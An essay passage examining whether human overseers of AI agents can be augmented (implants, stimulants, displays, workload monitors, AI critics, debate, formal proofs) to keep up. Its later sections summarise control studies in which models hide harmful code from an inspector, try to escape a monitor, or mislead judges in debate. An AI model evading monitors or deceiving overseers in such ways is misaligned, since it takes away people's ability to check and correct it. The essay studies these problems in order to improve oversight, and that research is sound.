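The first term on the right measures how well the brain signals fit a sentence. The second is the language model's estimate of how likely people are to say it. Suppose an overseer tries to say "you can't deploy", and the signals fit this three times as well as "you can deploy". If the language model assigns "you can deploy" five times the probability, because people usually approve, the combined odds are 5 to 3 in favour of the wrong sentence, and the decoder prints an approval.

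For everyday conversation, this method removes far more errors than it causes. It suits oversight less well, because an overseer's most important messages are often unexpected. A decoder trained on a thousand approvals will need unusually clear signals to output a refusal.

Text prediction saves the user effort and makes the text appear sooner, but it doesn't increase the number of choices the user makes per second. If a language model can predict the end of a sentence, that ending carries little information, and the estimate of one bit per character already accounts for this.

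Neuralink has taken prediction further with a cursor mode, described by Antipov, in which the system estimates the user's intended target from brain activity and immediately moves the pointer there, without the user steering it. Zheng and Meister suggest the same principle for a paralysed person with a robotic exoskeleton, who could say "Siri: sip beer" and leave the movements to the machine.

An implant could similarly start an AI agent. Choosing one of eight prepared jobs takes only 3 bits, and the agent might then work for hours. The agent does that work, though, and a button or a spoken word could start it just as well. In Loosmore's example of leverage, a person spent 60 minutes on an agent's ten-hour job, including 30 describing it. If five of those 30 minutes were spent dictating the instructions and an implant cut them to zero, leverage would rise from 10 to 10.9. Deciding what to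 ask for and reviewing the result would take as long as before.

Who directs the work then depends on how much the machine fills in and whether the person can still refuse it. If Harrell's decoder corrects a wrongly decoded word and he reads the sentence before it goes out, he is the author. If a decoder turns a vague intention to tidy up some files into a list of 40 deletions, it has made most of the decisions, even if the user recognises the idea as their own. Paradromics warns that users who rely on an AI copilot in this way often lose their agency. Jiang would treat such a list as the user's own expression only if the user had confirmed it and was willing to take responsibility for it.

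Someone therefore has to check the decoder's output, and the user is the obvious person to do it. Users can read much faster than they can produce text through an implant, so checking takes relatively little time. A user who produces 75 words a minute and reads each sentence back at 238 words a minute before sending it would have an effective speed of about 57. Checking only the commands that are hard to reverse would take even less time. However, users are likely to miss some errors, for the same reasons that people overlook machines' mistakes elsewhere. In the study of Harrell's use at home, 92 per cent of sentences were at least mostly correct, but more than 14,000 were not.

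A paralysed user may also have to object to the decoder's mistakes through the same decoder. A healthy overseer could say no aloud, and the safest arrangement would be for them to confirm serious decisions by voice or by hand, without the decoder. But they could then confirm those decisions no faster than they can speak or move their hands, which is the limit Musk wanted the implant to remove.

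## Drugs, stimulation, added senses and better displays

Few overseers will have surgery to keep up with a machine, but many already drink coffee, and nearly all use some kind of display. These cheaper augmentations can bring a tired or poorly equipped person up to the level they reach when rested and well equipped, or they can raise that level. Only raising it would change the limit in premise 1, but helping people reach it could still prevent accidents, since many overseers work night shifts or use poor software.

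### Drugs in rested and tired people

Researchers often report a drug's effect as a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between average scores on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect of 0.2, conventionally called small, means the average person on the drug does better than 58 per cent of people on the placebo.

Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, has an even smaller effect in people who are not short of sleep. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies of three drugs in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* and estimated modafinil's overall effect at 0.12 standard deviations, or about two points on an IQ scale. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) estimated it at 0.10 from 19 trials. In the 2020 analysis, methylphenidate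 (Ritalin) had a somewhat larger effect, and d-amphetamine had no significant effect.

Tired people gain much more. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived people, most of them soldiers or special-forces trainees. *Effects of acute caffeine consumption following sleep loss* (Irwin, Khalesi and colleagues, 2019), a larger analysis of the general population, found a similar benefit for attention.

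| Drug | People tested | Ability | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | Rested | All abilities combined | 0.12 |
| Methylphenidate | Rested | All abilities combined | 0.21 |
| Methylphenidate | Rested | Sustained attention | 0.42 |
| Caffeine | Sleep-deprived, military | Vigilance and response | 0.73 |
| Caffeine | Sleep-deprived, military | Complex thinking | 0.54 |
| Caffeine | Sleep-deprived, general | Accuracy on attention tests | 0.68 |

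The figure of 0.42 for methylphenidate is the table's best evidence that a drug can improve a rested person's attention, but it is uncertain. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), methylphenidate did not significantly speed up the reactions of 16 rested men on a test of sustained attention. Caffeine did speed up reactions in another 16. But James and Rogers argued in *Effects of Caffeine on Performance and Mood* (2005) that such gains mostly come from relieving withdrawal, which returns people to their normal performance, because regular coffee drinkers usually have to give up caffeine before the test.

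The case for stimulants is stronger on night shifts. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) tested 32 Dutch air force staff who had been awake for about 17 hours. Both drugs reduced the overnight loss of vigilance, and modafinil was still working better than caffeine eight hours after the dose, but neither significantly improved how accurately people kept a moving dot on its target. *Coffee can't fix all the cognitive impairments* (Young, 2022) reports that caffeine helps a lot with continuous monitoring after a bad night but does not restore every ability that sleep loss impairs. A person who feels alert may therefore still be judging badly. The review *Sleep deprivation* warns that repeated doses of modafinil during long sleep loss may not stop the decline and could make people overconfident,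 a dangerous combination in someone who has to decide when to hand over to a colleague.

Most of these tests are simple. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder one, the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable combination of items that stays within a weight limit. An overseer who has an hour to review an agent's changes, some risky and some slow to read, faces the same kind of problem. Forty people each attempted it on modafinil, methylphenidate, d-amphetamine and a placebo, on different days. On the drugs, they generally worked longer and moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but each move added less value and their final choices were worth slightly less, so lack of effort was not what limited them in this experiment. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. People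 who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, apparently because they searched less systematically.

### Electrical stimulation and brain training

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, typically 1 to 2 milliamps, through electrodes on the scalp. The US Air Force has tested it as a way to keep operators alert. In *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)*, Nelson and colleagues stimulated people during a 40-minute simulated air-traffic task. Detections rose and false alarms fell relative to a control. Reversing the current also prevented the decline in vigilance, so it is unclear what the current was doing.

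McIntire and colleagues then compared the method with caffeine over 30 hours without sleep, in *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine* (2014). Three groups of ten people received real stimulation, caffeine gum, or a sham version of both. Stimulation prevented the drop in vigilance and left people feeling less tired than caffeine did, and the researchers concluded that its benefits last several hours. The study again shows only that stimulation can offset fatigue, and its groups were very small.

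A trial with US Army helicopter pilots tested a task closer to supervising a machine. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Aviator Performance During Simulated Flight*, Feltman and Kelley (2024) had 22 pilots fly a Black Hawk simulator and introduced an emergency at the end. Pilots who received stimulation during the flight followed a more precise approach path afterwards than pilots who received it beforehand. This result compares groups of 12 and 10 on one stage of the flight, and the groups did not differ significantly on the secondary measures.

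Results for brain stimulation are inconsistent across the wider literature. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, lists many studies that found no effect on vigilance and several that found a benefit. In *Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation*, stimulation made no difference to performance on Mackworth's clock, the original test of the vigilance decrement. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* offers one possible reason, and if the title is right, stimulation would help least on a quiet watch. In *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024) analysed 721 effects from 106 reports, including 93 effects on vigilance, to find settings that reliably work. Most choices, such as electrode position or current strength,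 gave no consistent advantage, so an employer who bought the equipment today would not know which settings to use.

The evidence on brain training is clearer and mostly negative. In *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people practise computer exercises for six weeks. The participants improved on the exercises but not on untrained tests, even closely related ones. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, combined earlier meta-analyses and found an average benefit of zero for dissimilar tasks after allowing for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The student who learned to recall 79 digits but only about six letters fits this pattern. Overseers would probably gain more from spending the same time practising on the faults they have to catch.

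### A channel through the skin

Sensory substitution converts information that normally arrives through one sense into signals for another. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues seated blind people in a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the picture from a television camera on their skin. With practice, they learned to recognise objects. Other devices add a sense that people lack. *Beyond Sensory Substitution* (Nagel et al., 2005) describes a belt that always vibrates on the side facing north. Four people wore it for six weeks, and two reported that it had changed how they perceived space.

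The skin takes in information at about the same rate as the other channels in Zheng and Meister's survey. Bach-y-Rita's chair could deliver up to 4,000 bits per second if each of its 400 points could switch on or off ten times a second, but that is the interface's capacity rather than the person's. In *Information Transmission with a Multifinger Tactual Display*, Tan, Durlach and colleagues (1999) measured how much people can take in by moving and vibrating the thumb and two fingers in different patterns. People could distinguish the equivalent of about 90 patterns, or 6.5 bits, and took in at most about 12 bits per second when patterns followed one another. A Braille reader who manages 100 words a minute takes in about 8 bits per second, by the conversion used earlier for typing. The back senses less detail than the fingertips. In *Using Space and Time to Encode Vibrotactile Information*,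 Novich and Eagleman (2015) found that people could reliably distinguish two patterns on the lower back only if they were at least 6 centimetres apart, so a vest will not let anyone read an agent's code.

A channel of this kind can still be useful if the eyes are already busy. According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which he reviewed in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), two tasks interfere less if they draw on different mental resources. Seeing and hearing use partly separate resources, so a driver can listen to directions more safely than read them. Handling words and handling spatial layouts also use partly separate resources, and other researchers have extended the idea to touch. But the separation between the senses applies only to perception. Thinking about the information and choosing a response draw on resources that all the senses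 share, which fits Pashler's finding that people can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to find which machine has raised an alert and 12 seconds to decide what to do. A vibration on the side of the body nearest the machine cuts the search to 2 seconds, so each alert takes 14 seconds instead of 20, and the operator can handle 43 per cent more alerts. If the alert is instead about a code change that takes 1 second to find and 10 minutes to judge, even a perfect new sense would save less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

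Experiments with pilots support the first case. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter studied how well pilots noticed when an aircraft's automation had changed its own mode, a task much like supervising an agent. Pilots who felt the change as a vibration on the wrist detected it faster and more often than pilots with only the usual visual indication, and did no worse on their other visual tasks. A meta-analysis by Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012), *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays*, found that adding vibrations to visual cues generally helped. Replacing visual alerts with vibrations also helped, but replacing visual directions did not.

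Such a cue might have helped the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, who often failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. But it only corrects a lapse of attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that people's detection also declines over time when the signals are sounds or vibrations, so using touch instead of sight for a long watch would not avoid fatigue.

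### Turning a search into a glance

A display can help more than a new sense because it can reduce the work a decision takes. The table shows how many files each of eight coding agents has read and changed in the past hour. One agent is behaving differently from the rest.

| Agent | Files read | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 12 |
| B | 340 | 35 |
| C | 210 | 20 |
| D | 90 | 9 |
| E | 110 | 29 |
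| F | 180 | 19 |
| G | 300 | 31 |
| H | 150 | 14 |

To find the answer in the table, the reader has to divide one column by the other eight times and remember the results, because the numbers in each column look ordinary on their own. Seven agents changed between 9 and 11 per cent as many files as they read, and agent E changed 26 per cent. On a graph of files changed against files read, seven dots lie almost on a straight line and E sits well above it, so the reader can spot E without dividing. With 80 agents, the table would need 80 divisions, but an outlier would still stand out on the graph at a glance.

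Larkin and Simon explained this effect in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). A diagram can hold the same information as a list but take much less work to use, because it groups the things a person has to compare and lets them see conclusions they would otherwise have to reason out. In terms of the argument against human oversight, the graph reduces R(s), the amount of information a person needs, without changing C, the amount they can use in an hour. For this fault, it also nearly stops R(s) from growing with the number of agents, and no drug has a comparable effect.

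The designer still had to know that the ratio of changes to reading was worth plotting. An agent that changed 12 wrong files out of 120 would fall on the same line as the others. Some control room designers have tried to address this problem with ecological interface design, which displays the physical laws a plant must obey. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out and the level is not rising, the display shows the mismatch, whatever the cause. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) tested such displays with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. With the displays, operators understood the situation better in scenarios for which they had no written procedure, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. In the other scenarios the displays brought no consistent improvement, and operators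 occasionally did worse with them on some measures.

This is encouraging, because a plant most needs people when a fault has no procedure. The same approach may be hard to apply to AI agents. A leaking pipe has to show up as missing water, but no comparable law guarantees a visible sign when an agent deletes the wrong customer's record. Bookkeeping has the closest equivalent, since every payment must leave one account and enter another.

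Good displays can also hold so much of users' attention that they miss other events. A head-up display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, so the pilot doesn't have to look down. *Costs and Benefits of Head-Up Display Use* (Fadden, Ververs and Wickens, 1998) combined the available studies and found that pilots generally followed their flight path more accurately with the display but were worse at detecting unexpected events. In an early simulator study, *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980), some pilots landing with such a display failed to notice another aircraft on the runway.

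In one trial, augmented reality made surgeons more accurate but less likely to notice the unexpected. For *Surgeons Blinded by Enhanced Navigation* (2013), Dixon, Daly and colleagues asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope to a target inside a cadaver. Fifteen of them saw the outlines of important anatomy on the video, and the other 17 saw the plain video. The group with outlines came within a median of 2.1 millimetres of the target, compared with 4.1 for the others. The researchers had also placed two surprises close to the target, a screw and a sign of a serious complication. Twelve of the 17 with the plain video noticed at least one of these, compared with one of the 15 with outlines, who noticed only the screw.

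The outlines helped the surgeons with the task they were designed for but made them miss almost everything else. Such a display is a poor choice for an overseer if the system already does the expected part well, because the overseer is there to catch the unexpected. A sensible test of any oversight display would therefore include faults that its designers had not planned for, as Burns and colleagues' test did.

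### Machines that watch the operator

If people cannot handle more work, a machine might detect when they are overloaded and take over some of it. DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme pursued this idea in the early 2000s. *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment* (St. John, Kobus and colleagues, 2004) describes the programme's first large experiment, which tested 20 measures of mental activity on people doing a simulated military command task. The measures included brain signals, pupil size, heart rate, posture and how hard people pressed the mouse. Eleven of the 20 detected changes in mental activity. Contractors then built systems that acted on such signals, including one by Honeywell that held back less urgent radio messages when a soldier seemed overloaded.

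*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò et al., 2016) reports a more realistic test with 12 student air-traffic controllers in a simulator in Toulouse. The system estimated their workload from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. It switched on extra automated support when the estimate passed a threshold, and left the support off when workload was low so that the students would not become bored. The support came on mostly during the busiest periods and reduced the students' workload. The signal is therefore good enough to time the help sensibly, but the study does not show that controllers could handle more aircraft safely, or that brain signals do better than counting the aircraft. *Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive AI* describes a prototype that applies a similar idea to AI assistants, adjusting the assistant's behaviour according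 to workload and engagement readings from a consumer headset.

Errors in the estimate matter more than an accuracy figure suggests, because overload may be rare. In the OFFSET swarm exercise, commanders exceeded the overload threshold about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, if a detector recognised 90 per cent of overloaded moments and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, nearly four out of five of its interventions would come when the person was coping.

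*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating workload without sensors on the body. In its example, a sailor on a submarine oversees an AI system that monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices for intrusions. A few rules would estimate how busy the crew is from records the submarine already keeps of its depth, the number of vessels it is tracking and how often it turns. More than 15 tracked vessels, for instance, would mean a high load. Separate rules would estimate how exposed the submarine is to attack, which depends mainly on whether its communications are on.

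For each of the AI's findings, the system would then either handle the finding itself and log it, show the sailor the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or, if communications allowed, send it to experts ashore. It would hold back minor alerts during a torpedo attack with no outside connection and show more in a quiet period with the radio on. It would regularly require a full review to keep the sailor from approving everything by habit, and it would save every hidden finding for later audit.

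Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them, and judged 83 per cent to be false alarms. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are genuine and the team can handle about 1,480, so it has enough capacity for all the genuine ones if something can pick them out. Knowing how busy the operator is does not by itself improve that selection.

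Hiding alerts during busy periods may even make intrusions harder to detect. Conklin and colleagues point out that an intrusion can appear as a slow series of medium-severity alerts in different parts of the network, which an overloaded person fails to connect. If a system hid those alerts one by one, the person would have no chance to connect them. The designers' rule that high exposure always lowers the threshold for showing alerts would help only when the exposure estimate was right. The designers have not yet tested their central hypothesis, that a submarine's own records can predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

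All these systems protect the operator by moving judgement to the machine, and they move the most when the operator is busiest. That may be the best available choice during a torpedo attack. But it keeps people in charge, and so counts against premise 4, only if someone reviews the decisions hidden from the operator later, when there is time, and can still undo them.

### Raising intelligence itself

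Some writers on AI safety want to make people substantially more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to warn of extinction from AI, has argued that the world should stop developing more powerful systems and use the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve the safety problem. In *Overview of Strong Human Intelligence Amplification Methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen compared methods including brain implants and drugs, and favoured genetic methods applied before birth.

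The most developed of these is embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a clinic can estimate from their DNA how they are likely to compare on a trait that many genes influence. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to about 11.5 IQ points if scientists could read the relevant genes perfectly, which they cannot. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors available then. Larger gains would need repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory or editing many genes at once, and nobody has shown that either is safe in people.

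A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053, which may be too late to help oversee AI, since companies replace their models within months. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman, proposed avoiding this delay by editing a large number of genes in the brain cells of living adults. That would require a safe way to deliver the editing tools throughout the brain. Many of the relevant genes may also act while the brain is growing, in which case editing them in adults would achieve little.

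Yudkowsky would halt AI development during the delay, so his plan depends on governments agreeing to stop it for decades. The plan also has a different aim from everyday oversight. Cleverer people might find better ways to check AI systems, or to build ones that need less checking, and one such discovery could be worth more than many alert reviewers. They would help much less with the daily volume of work, since even someone who read twice as fast as normal would fall far behind a single busy agent.

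## AI assistants as an extension of the overseer

An AI assistant is the only augmentation that can speed up along with the system it helps to oversee, because it can read as fast as that system writes. It might read 10,000 lines of new code and show the overseer the three that look dangerous. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. They reduce R(s), the information the person needs, without changing C, the information a person can use in an hour. To refute premise 4, they must help people reach better verdicts that are still their own.

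### Critics

A critic is a model that reads another model's work and points out flaws. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. It received a question and an answer, such as a short program, and wrote comments attached to passages quoted from the answer (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To train it, OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and explain each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded the critic for critiques that contractors would rank highly.

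CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often than the contractors did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete or add to, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT. But their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

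OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave such low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because the critic selected which answers were reviewed again, but much of the help an overseer needs is in deciding what to check.

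The code in these tests was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not include bugs spread over many parts of a program. More recent AI critics can handle much longer work. In November 2026, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone still has to decide whether each reported problem is real, so a critic reduces an overseer's need to search more than it reduces the need for expertise.

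### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers while a person decides which one is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Debate could also greatly reduce how much the person has to examine. Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. Each states a total for the first half and a total for the second. The judge confirms that each model's two figures add up to its overall total, then picks a half on which the models disagree. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one round, so the amount the judge must check grows with the logarithm of the work. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a similar method for less tidy questions, in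 which the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. But many arguments do not divide this cleanly, and a dishonest model can make one so long and tangled that its opponent cannot find the faulty step.

The best-known experiment with human judges is reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of a model that had the text debated for three rounds, each defending a different answer. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

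Judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with the single adviser and 88 per cent with debate. People who had read the stories scored at least 89 per cent on such questions. A typical story had about 5,300 words and a debate had at most 900, so judges who saw a debate were nearly as accurate as full readers after about a sixth of the reading. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive but fell when the single adviser was.

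Later experiments with harder conditions for judges found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and gave the debaters no special access to the answer.

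| Experiment | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (unaided) | 88% | 60% (unaided), 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In all three experiments, debate helped people and did better than a single adviser. In the last one, though, judges' final accuracy was only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3 per cent. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right three-quarters of the time, so an organisation could pass the less confident verdicts to an expert.

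Debate has also failed in some experiments. Carro and colleagues cite early experiments in which short debates did not help people answer questions about stories, and a debate format tested at Google DeepMind, described below, did not help people check facts. In the most successful experiment, debaters had evidence that the judges lacked and a reliable way to show it to them. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the better result, but it fits the finding that explanations help mainly when they make an answer easier to check.

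### Dividing the work

People can also judge a large task one part at a time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A person could rate any step without having read the book. Readers who knew the books scored only about 5 per cent of the final summaries as highly as an average human-written one. This approach can fail even when every part looks right, because a summary of chapter 2 may leave out a detail that doesn't seem important until chapter 20.

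In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with a division of labour. The Google DeepMind team had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. For each sentence, the AI listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and the team used the share of runs that agreed as the AI's confidence.

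The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time. Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the other sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent, although people examined only about one sentence in seven.

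The researchers then gave people nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy, which rose from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent for individuals. With this help and majority voting, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained nothing on balance. A one-round debate had no significant effect.

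The benefit did not last. After more practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations then no longer improved their performance on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made it worse. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant still helps. The method also cuts the human work to a seventh, but that work would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of sentences, because about the same share would be difficult.

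### When a person adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

How well a person and an AI perform together depends strongly on which of them is better at the task. The pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was the better partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was. One research group's work shows this contrast clearly because it used the same procedure for different tasks.

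| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For example, people who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. Human-AI pairs also did worse than the better partner working alone when choosing among fixed options, but not when writing or designing something. Approving or rejecting an agent's work is a choice among fixed options, and the AI may increasingly be the better judge.

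Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the ones from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall loss or gain. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) suggests that the problem persists. It used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Pairs of a person and an AI beat unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as in the fact-checking experiment, though this comparison does not prove that dividing the work caused the difference.

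*AutoAnalysis* also illustrates the problem it studies, because nobody could easily repeat all the agents' reading. The researchers examined 30 papers at each stage and had another company's model check more. Even if they had found no errors in 30 papers, the error rate could still have been nearly one in ten.

These studies measured performance on tasks with known answers. An organisation may keep a person in charge even where the AI scores better, because the AI could deliberately mislead them or because someone has to be accountable. The person's job is then to guard against rare or hidden failures, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do it.

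### When the overseen system is much stronger

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how oversight fares as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI being overseen grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to maintain it. In one, a model hid a harmful function in a program and another inspected the code. In another, an AI tried to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tried to stop it. The other two were debate before an AI judge and Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor.

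The researchers rated each model with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the overseer's score in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A general Elo score measured models' overall ability, based on people's votes between their answers. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90 per cent of the time would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

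| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden code | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape | 9.4% |

The baseline for the debate figure is 50%, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap widened.

The overseers were AI models, so these percentages do not apply directly to people, and the games are much simpler than real work. The detailed results are less discouraging than the totals. On the main set of debate questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading a judge. In the hidden-code game, stronger models more often produced a harmful function that worked, but those functions were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues conclude that oversight should use tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra intelligence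 helps the overseer more than the opponent.

### Proofs that nobody has read

The clearest example of such a task comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed over months with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At an hour a page, a mathematician would need about 120 working years to read one.

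The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had confirmed:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
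- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
- Every step is valid. Lean's kernel, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, accepted the proof, and so did independent checkers written in other programming languages.

Computers did nearly all of this. The formal statement, which is a few lines long, needed human mathematical judgement. It states that every input at which the function equals zero, apart from some known exceptions, has a real part of one half. People also had to check the definitions those lines rest on, but checking the statement and definitions would take no longer if the proof were ten times as long. No one has to trust Claude either, because the kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. In this case, the information an overseer needs does not grow with the AI's work, so premise 4 fails.

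People can also rely on such a proof before anyone has worked through it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, and both proofs came with formal versions. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand. The formal check does not show people why the theorem is true, as Torres points out for the Riemann hypothesis.

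The person still needs to take care when confirming the statement. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem in OpenAI's machine-checked proof was weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic explained in its paper that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean guarantees only the formal theorem, so anyone who relies on an announcement or a printed proof has to compare it with what Lean checked.

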